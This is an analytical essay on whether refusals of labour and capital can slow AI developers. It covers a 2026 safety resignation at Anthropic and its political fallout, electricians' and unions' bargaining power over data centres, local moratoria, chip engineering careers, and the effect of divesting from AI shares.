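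Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep top researchers, which suggests that some investors believe the effect is real.

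If a good reputation attracts staff, a public resignation could deprive a developer of far more people than the one who resigns. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, according to Antonin, and was then put to work on pretraining. That reputation had helped the company recruit someone to make its models more capable. Anyone with Coxon's outlook who read his resignation would presumably be harder to recruit. A fall in the share of candidates accepting Anthropic's offers would be good evidence of this, but developers rarely publish such numbers.

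### The Coxon resignation

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful. Coxon suggested that fixing the problem might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

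Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and needed six for any of his shares to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial stake in one of the companies he was criticising. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. His resignation was therefore a warning about the future from someone who knew the industry well, and it did not expose any specific misconduct.

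The case was unusual because people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon, as did Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Dozens of other people in the industry publicly supported Coxon, according to a CNN report quoted by Slashdot.

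By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software engineer's blog post, compares this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, drew about 6 million views when he left in 2024 with a similar complaint, and Mrinank Sharma drew about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, so seniority does not explain the difference.

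The blogger attributes the resignation's spread to Coxon's colleagues, whose agreement turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, puts more weight on timing. The attack on Hugging Face and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had already drawn the public's attention, so an ordinary resignation spread in a way that earlier ones had not. Lambert thinks Coxon did not expect the reaction, but Coxon had made some preparations, since *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post.

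Politicians reacted within two days. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers were calling for new rules, and Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". The following week, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council had invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, when the council was considering a package of AI safety bills.

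The companies responded too. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both welcomed the plan. But Amodei did not accept the ban Coxon had suggested, and wrote that his proposal "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

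### How much did the resignation change?

Anthropic probably lost little work when Coxon resigned. He was one of many researchers there and had joined only four months earlier, and nothing in the public record suggests that his departure delayed a model. Almost all of the resignation's effect came from publicity. If he had left quietly for a job outside AI, the effect would probably have been too small to detect.

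It deserves the most credit for the statements by Coxon's colleagues, because several of them were direct replies to him. Even here it doesn't deserve full credit, because Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked hours before Coxon's first post whether things were moving too fast.

The resignation also clearly helped to set off political alarm, but little law had followed by December. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Washington as intransigent a week after the post. Before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, and the New York council already had its bills. There was also some backlash. Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’* (2026) reported that the Republican senator Bernie Moreno had attacked Amodei's "alarmist approach". In December, AI safety bills were still in congressional committees,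 according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

It is harder to say whether Coxon influenced Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, which came four days after he resigned. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed at which AI is improving itself and to the attack on Hugging Face, both of which came before Coxon's post. He also took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a petition that AI workers had signed in July. His account isn't conclusive, because he might not want to credit someone who had just accused his company of recklessness. Still, the resignation seems more likely to have affected the timing and tone of the policy than to have caused it.

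Critics suggest other motives for the call to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) argues that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. Both explanations could be partly right even if the safety concerns were sincere, but to the extent they are right, the resignation explains less of the call to slow down.

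By November, Coxon's influence is very difficult to trace. Democrats demanded new restrictions late that month in response to Axios's reporting on safety alarms inside AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Coxon may have made employees more willing to talk to reporters, or he may have had nothing to do with the reporting.

If Lambert is right that the public was ready to be alarmed, another resignation or accident might have set off the alarm a few weeks later. Anyone hoping to copy Coxon may therefore find that publicity, like labour, is replaceable. Coxon may have brought the alarm forward by weeks or months. That could still matter a great deal if AI is advancing as fast as he believes, and it was a large effect for giving up four months' worth of unvested shares.

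For most people, though, the expected effect is much smaller. The next engineer to resign over safety will be repeating a message the public has already heard. She is more likely to get attention if she has something new to report and colleagues who will confirm it, but she should not expect 169 million views. Coxon does not seem to have resigned as part of a plan. He later said he had acted partly out of hopelessness about the future, and when asked what he would do next, he had no idea.

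### Scarce researchers and automated research

Researchers have the most bargaining power when developers can hardly replace them. Brookings' *Researchers United?* argues that people who care about the future of AI should pay more attention to the people who build it and less to their chief executives. By October 2026 there was some evidence for this. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenged their employers' strategy, which they could do because the companies needed them.

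Researchers and other employees at OpenAI have said they helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

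OpenAI's spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the pace of its own technical progress ultimately drives its policy. Executives were also adapting to a political backlash that would have existed without the researchers. The researchers' leverage also had limits. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which it said had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe.

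Most of this influence came from people who had not left. Executives probably listened because these people might leave, but a researcher who does leave can no longer use that threat.

Automation may weaken the threat to leave. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

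AI tools could at first make each engineer more valuable. If one engineer with these tools now does what eight did before, her resignation leaves a gap eight times as large, though the real figure is surely lower because writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much progress. But the developer keeps the tools when she leaves, and a colleague may be able to take over her projects quickly. Once AI can do the whole job, including deciding what to work on, the developer can replace her by buying more computing power, and *s* in the earlier formula becomes very large.

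One researcher who had recently left a leading company told CNN that self-improving AI could substantially reduce the staff's bargaining power, because models could do many of their jobs just as well. CNN reported that this fear partly explained the urgency in September.

If they are right, a researcher or engineer who intends to refuse should do so while the company still needs her. If she waits for perfect evidence of danger, her refusal may no longer hurt the company. Acting early also carries a risk, because a developer that cannot rely on its staff has another reason to automate their work. That risk seems smaller to me than it first appears, because developers are already automating research as fast as they can for commercial reasons.

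Engineers who mostly write code to someone else's design will probably lose their leverage first. The few people who choose research directions, or whom the public and the government trust to say whether a model is safe, may keep theirs longer.

### Who remains when cautious people leave?

Resignations over safety remove worried employees, which can weaken opposition inside the company. Suppose a team of 100 includes 30 people who would object to a reckless release. If 15 of them leave, and only one in ten of their replacements would object, the team is left with about 17 objectors. The company has then lost almost half of its internal opposition, though hardly any labour.

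The laboratory experiment by Schneider and his colleagues gives some reason to expect this, since the people who minded immoral work least were the most likely to take it. OpenAI offers a real example of George's problem at the weapons laboratory, since many of those who joined Saunders in objecting to its draft safety policy later left.

How much this matters depends on the cautious person's role. Coxon had no formal responsibility for safety and little time to gain influence, so Anthropic's decisions probably became no more reckless without him. Hubinger's departure would matter more because he leads the work on alignment, and a successor less concerned about extinction could change what the company studies and what it tells the public.

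If Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, the danger is less serious at Anthropic, because a company that promotes from within would often replace one worried leader with another. The observation also shows the limits of relying on cautious staff, since these worried people already held senior positions while the company kept racing.

A resignation can also make the people who stay more outspoken. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks said more in public than most AI employees ever do, and they could confirm his account only because they still worked there. If everyone at Anthropic who shared Coxon's fears had resigned before him, his warning would have had far less support inside the company and might have had the same outcome as Sharma's.

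## Can workers who build chips, power plants and data centres slow AI developers?

In June 2026 WIRED reported that some electricians were turning down jobs at data centres, often for environmental or political reasons rather than fear of AI catastrophe. The same month, *AI’s Data Center Boom Is Turning Career Choices Into An Ethical Minefield* (Ascott, 2026) described a worker who left a six-figure clean-energy job at a company that now powers AI data centres.

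Some electricians take the work but dislike it. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) draws on interviews with members of nine union locals, or branches, that are building data centres. Many were angry about their working conditions, and many worried that the sites would raise their electricity bills, leave new members poorly trained or make their unions unpopular. One was working 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site near Silicon Valley that was so crowded that people yelled at each other to move ladders. He and an apprentice in Ohio used false names because union officers don't want members to criticise the projects publicly.

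Others are glad of the work. Hsu's *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, a report for NPR, describes Jimmy Herrera, an apprentice near Washington, D.C., who knows that many people oppose what he is building. But he earns $43 an hour, more for overtime, and has just started working 60 hours a week. He has a seven-year-old daughter and is saving for a home. A colleague says he would rather have a data centre nearby than another neighbourhood full of people.

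Most of the data centres Herrera's local has built are for uses like cloud storage, banking and streaming, although it has a $100 billion AI project coming up. An electrician in the local who objected only to AI developers would have had no reason to refuse most of its past work.

An electrician's reasons for refusing also affect what would change his mind. If he objects to the water a site uses, the developer can win him back with a better cooling system and still install every chip it planned. Only someone who objects to the AI itself would keep refusing.

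### How much bargaining power do electricians have?

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main US electricians' union, estimates that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre, according to *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026). The estimate presumably covers equipment such as switchgear as well as wages, but not the computers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the shortage of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's data centre expansion in the US. Some of the company's electricians commute from 75 miles away.

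The shortage will be slow to fix. AI may require more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade. About 20,000 electricians retire each year, and an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labour shortages. Oracle disputes the report and says its projects are on schedule.

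But the labour shortage also makes the work very well paid, so workers give up more money by refusing it. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, are moving to sites that pay at least three times as much. Data centres provide about half the work of Herrera's union local. Levy's *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (2026) reports that they account for at least 40% of building trades members' hours in central Ohio.

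Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places. A would-be apprentice who stays away on principle therefore makes almost no difference, because another applicant will take the place. A qualified electrician is much harder to replace at short notice.

### What if 5% of electricians refused?

The effect depends on *s* and *d*, the elasticities of supply and demand that determine how replaceable a researcher is. If a small share of the workforce refuses, pay has to rise by roughly

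wage rise = share who refuse / (*s* + *d*)

and the share of the work that goes undone is *d* times the wage rise.

Take an invented AI data centre that costs $40 billion, of which $30 billion is for chips and $10 billion for the building. Suppose electrical work makes up half the cost of the building, and $1.5 billion of that is electricians' wages. Developers badly want the site finished, so *d* is low, say 0.1. If 5% of electricians refuse, the result depends on how easily others can take their place:

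| How easily others can step in | *s* | Wage rise | Work left undone | Extra wages | Extra wages as a share of the chips' cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many electricians can switch from other jobs | 1 | 4.5% | 0.5% | $68 million | 0.2% |
| Few can switch | 0.2 | 17% | 1.7% | $250 million | 0.8% |
| Nobody else is available | 0 | 50% | 5% | $750 million | 2.5% |

In the first two cases, the developer mostly pays more, and the extra is tiny compared with the cost of the chips. Only the third case causes much delay, adding about 19 days to a job that would have taken a year.

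The cost of leaving chips idle also explains why *d* is so low. If $30 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them in boxes costs $500 million a month. Losing 1% of the electricians would delay a one-year job by about 0.12 months, which would cost roughly $60 million. Those electricians' wages come to only $15 million, so the developer could pay their replacements several times the normal rate and still save money. That makes the wages reported from Abilene less surprising.

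Contractors can also ask the remaining electricians to work longer. If 1,000 people work 58 hours a week and 50 of them leave, the other 950 can make up the hours by working about 61 each. Exhausted people work more slowly and make mistakes, but longer hours can make up for the loss of 5% of workers for a while.

Higher pay can also draw in electricians from other work. Suppose one electrician turns down a data centre job and works at a hospital instead, while another leaves the hospital for the data centre because it pays more. The swap costs the developer only the extra pay, so the first electrician hasn't slowed AI. He may still have good reason to prefer the hospital, especially if he cares about complicity.

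Workers are most likely to cause a delay when many of them refuse at once, at a remote site, in a job that others have to wait for. The electricians who test high-voltage equipment before a site connects to the grid might have such a job. A short delay can be expensive for the contractor. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, lists tight schedules and agreed damages for lateness among the main risks of building data centres. But the contractor will therefore be willing to pay a great deal for a substitute, so even these electricians might have to refuse together to have much effect.

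Workers who refuse to build power plants will find it harder to slow AI developers without affecting others. A plant that feeds the public grid also supplies homes and hospitals, so delaying it hurts them as well. Workers can clearly target a data centre only when a plant is being built specifically for it. Power plant workers also have little reason to turn jobs down. Levy reports that the local boilermakers' union in southwestern Pennsylvania took on no apprentices for four years while power plants closed, and is now assembling a class of more than 200.

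### Would the sites go up without the unions?

Mark McManus leads the United Association, a union of plumbers and pipefitters. He told Levy that if his union had decided data centres were wrong for America and refused to build them, companies would have built them anyway: "They’re not stopping because of organized labor."

He is probably right in the long run, since one trade group estimates that only about a third of the people who build data centres belong to unions. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) also reports that Meta has tried to avoid union labour. But McManus says his members work on more than 90% of US data centre projects. If they all stopped at once, many sites would surely run late while contractors looked for other pipefitters, because a whole union is much harder to replace than any one member. The boom has also brought McManus's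 union record membership, which gives him a reason to play down what a refusal could do.

Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Herrera's local, argues that if unions refuse the work, the jobs will move to states where unions are weaker. That would help someone who wanted to protect a local river, but not someone worried about AI, because a model trained in another state is just as dangerous.

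The building trades accept the work and also campaign for more of it. Their federation, North America's Building Trades Unions, made agreements in 2026 with OpenAI, Meta and the investment company BlackRock to fund apprenticeships and hire more union members. Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) reports a similar training partnership with Microsoft. In return, the companies get political help. Union members argue for new sites at council meetings, sometimes as the only people there in favour. Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026) reports that the electricians' and plumbers' unions have also joined OpenAI and Blackstone, a property and finance company, in a campaign against bans on data centre construction.

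This help seems to work. SMACNA's *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026), from a contractors' association, credits unions with influencing or helping to defeat proposed restrictions in Illinois, Pennsylvania, Colorado and Maine. If so, unions might slow AI developers more by withholding political support than by withholding labour. A developer can usually replace an electrician by paying more, but it would have more trouble finding another group of local workers to tell a sceptical council that the project is good for the town.

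An electrician who wants to slow AI might achieve more by persuading his union local to stop campaigning for data centres than by turning down a job, and he could do it without giving up his income. But it would be hard, partly because he would have to ask colleagues to stop defending their own jobs. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers also has about 900,000 members, and Labor Notes' *New Caucus Powers Up In the Electrical Workers* reports that a new group of members pressing for more democracy in the union has 300.

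### Why are unions divided?

Several unions outside construction want limits on data centres. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) says that National Nurses United has endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passes safeguards on AI at work. The president of the flight attendants' union also wants a slowdown, though the union has not endorsed the bill. The American Federation of Teachers wants safeguards but not a halt. These unions mainly fear that employers will use AI to replace or monitor their members.

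In June 2026 the AFL-CIO, the federation most of these unions belong to, passed a resolution that tried to satisfy both sides. It called for companies to build data centres with union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs. It also called for more protection against AI at work.

The philosopher Evan Arnet traces the split to different ideas of what a union is for (*Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?*, 2026). Some think a union should look after its own members' pay and conditions, so electricians should support data centres and writers should oppose them. Others want unions to join wider social movements, or see all workers as sharing one struggle. Arnet adds that white-collar workers did not always help when machines threatened blue-collar jobs, so an electrician might feel he owes them little.

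People who hold these views disagree about jobs much more than they would about extinction. An AI takeover would kill or disempower electricians along with everyone else, so even a union concerned only with its own members has a reason to care about it. But the building trades lack members who think a takeover is likely enough to give up work over.

In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the veteran organiser Stephen Lerner argues that the data centre boom may be bad even for construction unions. About 80% of US construction workers belonged to a union at the end of the Second World War, and only 11% do now. He says that when union members move to the best-paid large projects, non-union firms take over the work they leave behind, as happened when Washington's metro was built in the 1970s and 1980s. Union members then have less work to return to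 when the large projects end.

By December 2026, according to Labor Notes, a few senior officers in the building trades had begun to compromise with opponents. The president of Pennsylvania's building trades council has urged communities to ask for changes to a project or money for schools before they reject it. Jacobin suggests that construction unions could use public hostility to demand more from AI companies on safety, job protection and the sharing of profits. Of these demands, only the one on safety might make AI itself less dangerous, and only if it covered how a developer trains and tests its models. Money for schools and hiring rules would not reduce the risk of AI takeover. For someone worried about that risk, they could even make things worse by persuading a town to accept a site it would otherwise have blocked.

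### What can a union legally refuse to do?

US labour law would restrict a union that wanted to boycott AI developers. Most union contracts, including the project labour agreements that often govern large sites, contain a no-strike clause. The union promises not to strike while the agreement lasts, and in return the employer usually accepts arbitration of disputes. If the union strikes anyway, it may have to pay damages, and the employer can fire the strikers.

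Even without such a clause, federal law bans secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures a neutral company to stop doing business with someone else. A union may strike against an employer over its own members' pay and conditions. But if the IBEW struck an electrical contractor to make it drop OpenAI as a customer, the strike would almost certainly be illegal, because the contractor would be the neutral company.

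A union's boycott can be illegal even if it is for a good cause. In 1980 the International Longshoremen's Association told its members to stop handling Soviet cargo to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. An American importer of Russian wood sued, and in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the boycott was illegal. The dockers had no quarrel with the importer or the shipping company, and only wanted to avoid helping a government they thought was doing wrong. A union that refused to build data centres because of the danger of AI would be in much the same legal position.

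The law restricts unions more than individual workers. An electrician can decline or quit a data centre job for any reason, though many union locals offer jobs from a list, and a member who declines too many may drop to the bottom. But if union officers encouraged members to refuse work in order to put pressure on a contractor, the refusals could become an illegal boycott. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to organise electricians, because refusals have more effect when people coordinate them.

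The law still allows unions to lobby for a moratorium or to stop lobbying against one. It therefore gives them the most freedom in politics, where they probably also have the most influence.

### Refusal by local governments

A town council can stop everyone from building on a piece of land, which no electrician can do. If it refuses a permit, the developer can't offer another council more money to issue one for the same site. The developer has to build elsewhere, so how easily it can replace the town depends on how many other places have land and power and will accept a data centre.

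Developers have fewer places in the US to build data centres. Labor Notes counts about 700 cities and counties that have banned or paused them, and five states that have suspended new approvals. New York was the first state to do so. In July 2026, its governor halted new permits for the largest sites until the state writes rules for them (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*). Texas has paused new connections to its grid during an audit. In November, voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

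Local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures reported by Construction Dive. That was almost as many as in all of 2025. There is no sign that electricians refusing work have had a comparable effect.

The total still overstates how much computing AI developers have lost, because it includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, some companies will have built elsewhere, and not every data centre is for AI. In October, contractors said that the scrutiny had done little to reduce demand and that large companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar sites (Obando, 2026, *Data center contractors learn to live with the backlash*). US spending on data centre construction grew by more than 32% in 2025, while construction as a whole shrank slightly (Juriga and Ray, 2026,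 *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition*).

| | One electrician refuses | A union refuses | A county refuses | A state refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer can do | Hire someone else | Hire non-union labour, or sue | Build in another county | Build in another state or abroad |
| Likely effect | Slightly higher pay | Possibly serious delay, for as long as the boycott survives in court | Delay, and a worse or costlier site | Longer delay, and fewer sites left for everyone |
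| Main weakness | Others want the work | Usually illegal | Neighbours may want the tax revenue | Other states may want the investment |

Local governments also worry mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and jobs, so a developer may be able to satisfy them. One company offered $110 million for schools and amenities in Maryland, but local politicians still shelved its plans. A ban based on these concerns could end once a developer brings its own power supply, even if its models have become more dangerous by then.

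Any resident can support restrictions, but doing so may be risky for those who work in the industry. Three Amazon engineers testified to Seattle's city council in favour of regulating data centres. The Next Web reports that they have filed a civil-rights complaint alleging that Amazon put them under investigation the day after the council passed a pause on new construction. A Seattle ordinance protects employees' political speech, but many cities have no such rule.

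### Should a worried engineer make chips?

Advanced chips depend on far fewer companies than data centres do. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips. If either stopped supplying the industry, nobody could replace it for years. Both companies therefore have great power over AI developers, but any one engineer has very little. Each company employs tens of thousands of people, and ASML could still make the same machines if an engineer resigned.

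Chip engineers also can't easily withhold work from AI developers without withholding it from other customers. ASML's machines make chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment as well as for AI. An engineer there can't limit their work to phone chips, whereas an electrician can choose to wire a school instead of a data centre. NVIDIA's engineers work more directly on AI, but they can't choose which developers use their designs.

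If the engineer stays, her work may add a lot of computing. Suppose she makes each chip deliver 0.01% more computing for its price. NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion to data centres in a single quarter of 2026, so her improvement would be worth about $10.8 million of extra computing a quarter. If a colleague would have made 90% of that improvement without her, she still adds over $1 million. Only the sales figure is real, but the example shows how a small improvement becomes large when a company applies it to every chip it sells.

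Faster chips also make a given model cheaper to train, so more companies can afford to train it. They would add to the hardware overhang that some people fear. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly therefore has good reasons not to spend a career making chips faster.

The best argument for taking such a job is that the knowledge is useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a career guide, encourages people with this expertise to move into AI governance. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a government can count and track much more easily than it can control ideas or data. Hardware specialists can estimate how fast computing power will grow, work out how to check who is training large models, or design security features that would help enforce limits on training. If governments ever agreed to such limits, they would need people who know whether the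 checks can work.

The guide estimated that in 2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time specialists were forecasting AI progress from hardware with extinction-level risks in mind, and 10 to 20 were working on other ways to govern computing. One more specialist would have increased the total by between 3% and 8%. The field has probably grown since, but an engineer who joined it would still be much harder to replace there than at NVIDIA.

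80,000 Hours sees industry jobs mainly as a way to gain skills and contacts. It warns that these jobs could speed up AI by accident and that people may find it hard to leave a high salary for policy work, and it suggests donating any income above a set amount. An engineer who plans to work at NVIDIA for three years and then move to government should probably decide in advance what she needs to learn there, because after three years of rising pay and promotions it will be easy to think of something else to learn.

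Some jobs in the industry could reduce risk directly. *Longtermist X-Risk Cases for working in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an online essay, argues for protecting chip designs and factories from tampering. A secretly altered design might let thieves or hostile governments steal a powerful model or take control of it. This security work does much less to make AI faster than most chip engineering does.

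The essay's second suggestion, spreading chip production across more countries, is more doubtful. Research on controlling AI needs a lot of computing, and most of the chips come from Taiwan, which could be cut off in a war. The essay argues that production elsewhere would let safety researchers keep getting chips. But developers could buy those chips too, and they have far more money to do so. The essay says production can be spread out without greatly increasing the world's total. Even then, the new factories would protect developers from a wartime chip shortage, one of the few things that might suddenly slow the whole industry. A war would be a terrible way to slow AI, but for someone whose main worry is the speed of AI development, more secure chip supplies are not automatically safer.

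## Does refusing to buy shares make it harder for a developer to raise money?

AI developers pay for chips and data centres partly with investors' money, so people with savings could try to slow them by refusing to hold their shares. But selling existing shares can affect a developer only through the share price.

Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $10 a share every year, and a share costs $100, so they earn 10%. Some of them decide the company is reckless and sell. The other investors already own as much of the company as they want at that price, so they will buy more only at a lower one, say $98. A buyer now earns 10.2%, and that becomes the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract investors. The company then drops a planned data centre that would earn 10.1% a year, which was worth building when its cost of capital was 10%.

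The argument depends on the size of the discount. If other investors would buy at $99.99, the cost of capital rises only from 10% to 10.001%, and hardly any project earns a return between those two rates.

### How big is the discount?

Two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out a formula for it. They compared a market in which everyone will hold any share with one in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies. The refusal raises the dirty companies' cost of capital, relative to the clean ones, by roughly

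rise in cost of capital = *m* × *V* × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, historically about 6% a year. The other three inputs describe the boycott:

- γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse. Everyone else has to buy what they sell, so the formula uses the ratio of refusers to non-refusers.
- *V* is the fraction of the stock market that they refuse to hold. The larger it is, the more the other investors have to absorb.
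- ρ is the correlation between the dirty shares and the rest of the market, which is 1 if they always move together. If they nearly do, investors will happily swap one for the other. If dirty shares carry risks of their own, investors want to be paid for holding extra.

To put numbers in, Berk and van Binsbergen counted a company as dirty if it was missing from FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet certain ethical standards. Dirty companies made up 27% of the US market, and their correlation with the clean ones was 0.93. Ethical funds held about 2% of the money in mutual funds. The result is

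6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

or less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Industry groups for ethical investing claim that as much as a third of all money follows ethical rules, which would raise the figure to about 0.11 points. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.0035 and 0.08 points. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk says that at least 86% of investors would have to refuse before the cost of capital rose by a full point.

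They also measured how share prices changed when companies joined or left the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021. Joining raised a company's price by 0.24%, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Because a share price reflects many years of expected profits, the implied change in the yearly cost of capital is much smaller.

This test is good evidence that existing ethical funds have little effect on prices. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a big boycott, because so little money follows the index. The largest fund of this kind held $12 billion in 2021, when the stock market was worth $50 trillion.

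### What would the formula give for AI companies?

AI companies make up a much larger share of the stock market than most industries that investors have shunned. Fortune (2025) reported that ten companies, many of them in technology, made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If AI-linked companies are 35% of the market and tobacco companies are 1%, the formula gives an effect 35 times as large for AI, other things being equal, because other investors would have to absorb 35 times as much stock.

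AI shares may also be harder to replace with other shares. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, AI-related sectors fell by about 14% while a group of industries with little exposure to AI rose by about 5%, according to *AI抛售超6万亿美元 低AI敞口行业逆势涨5%* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. This suggests that the correlation of 0.93 could be too high, though one episode can't establish a correlation.

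AI shares are also more volatile than the market. The full formula multiplies the result by the square of the ratio of the dirty shares' volatility to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen could ignore this factor because the dirty shares they studied were about as volatile as the market.

The table is an illustration with *V* at 35%. It gives the rise in AI companies' cost of capital in percentage points.

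| Share of wealth that refuses | Correlation 0.93 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.7, and 1.5 times as volatile as the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 33% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 1.2 |

On a $10 billion data centre, a rise of 0.02 percentage points costs about $2 million a year, which no developer would notice. A rise of 1.2 points costs $120 million a year and might stop some projects, but it would take a boycott by the owners of a third of the money in the market. US public pension funds hold up to $706.6 billion in AI-related assets, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026), while investors have at least $25.3 trillion in large companies directly exposed to AI. If those pension funds all sold, they would be selling less than 3% of that total.

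Because the AI industry is so large, each refusal has more effect, but refusing also costs the investor more. An investor who avoids tobacco gives up very little, while one who avoids AI gives up a third of the market, and AI shares have returned nearly twice as much as the whole market since the start of 2023 (Laidley, 2026, *What's Next for the AI Trade After the Midterms?*). That probably keeps the number of refusers low.

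The figures in the table are also for a boycott of everything linked to AI, including chip makers and cloud companies. An investor who objects only to the developers would refuse far fewer shares. If developers are 3% of the market, the figures fall by more than 90%, though high volatility would offset part of the fall.

Finally, the cost of capital matters only to a company that weighs returns against it. Denny Fish, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, told Laidley that the chief executives and founders all see AI as "existential". People who think their company's survival is at stake probably won't cancel a data centre because its expected return is a tenth of a percentage point too low.

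### Evidence from tobacco, coal and polluters

Other research suggests that refusing to buy shares can have a bigger effect than this formula implies. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied US companies that sell alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Pension funds and other institutions that have to worry about public opinion held less stock in these "sin" companies than in similar companies. The sin stocks also returned roughly 3% a year more than comparable ones, as we would expect if a boycott had kept their prices low.

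That is hundreds of times what the formula gives for ethical funds today, and for a much smaller target. Some of the gap must have other causes. Hong and Kacperczyk themselves pointed to the risk of lawsuits, for which tobacco investors would want compensation even without a boycott. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) that the extra return disappears after accounting for how profitable sin companies tend to be and how cautiously they tend to invest. Whatever the boycott cost tobacco companies, they kept selling cigarettes for decades.

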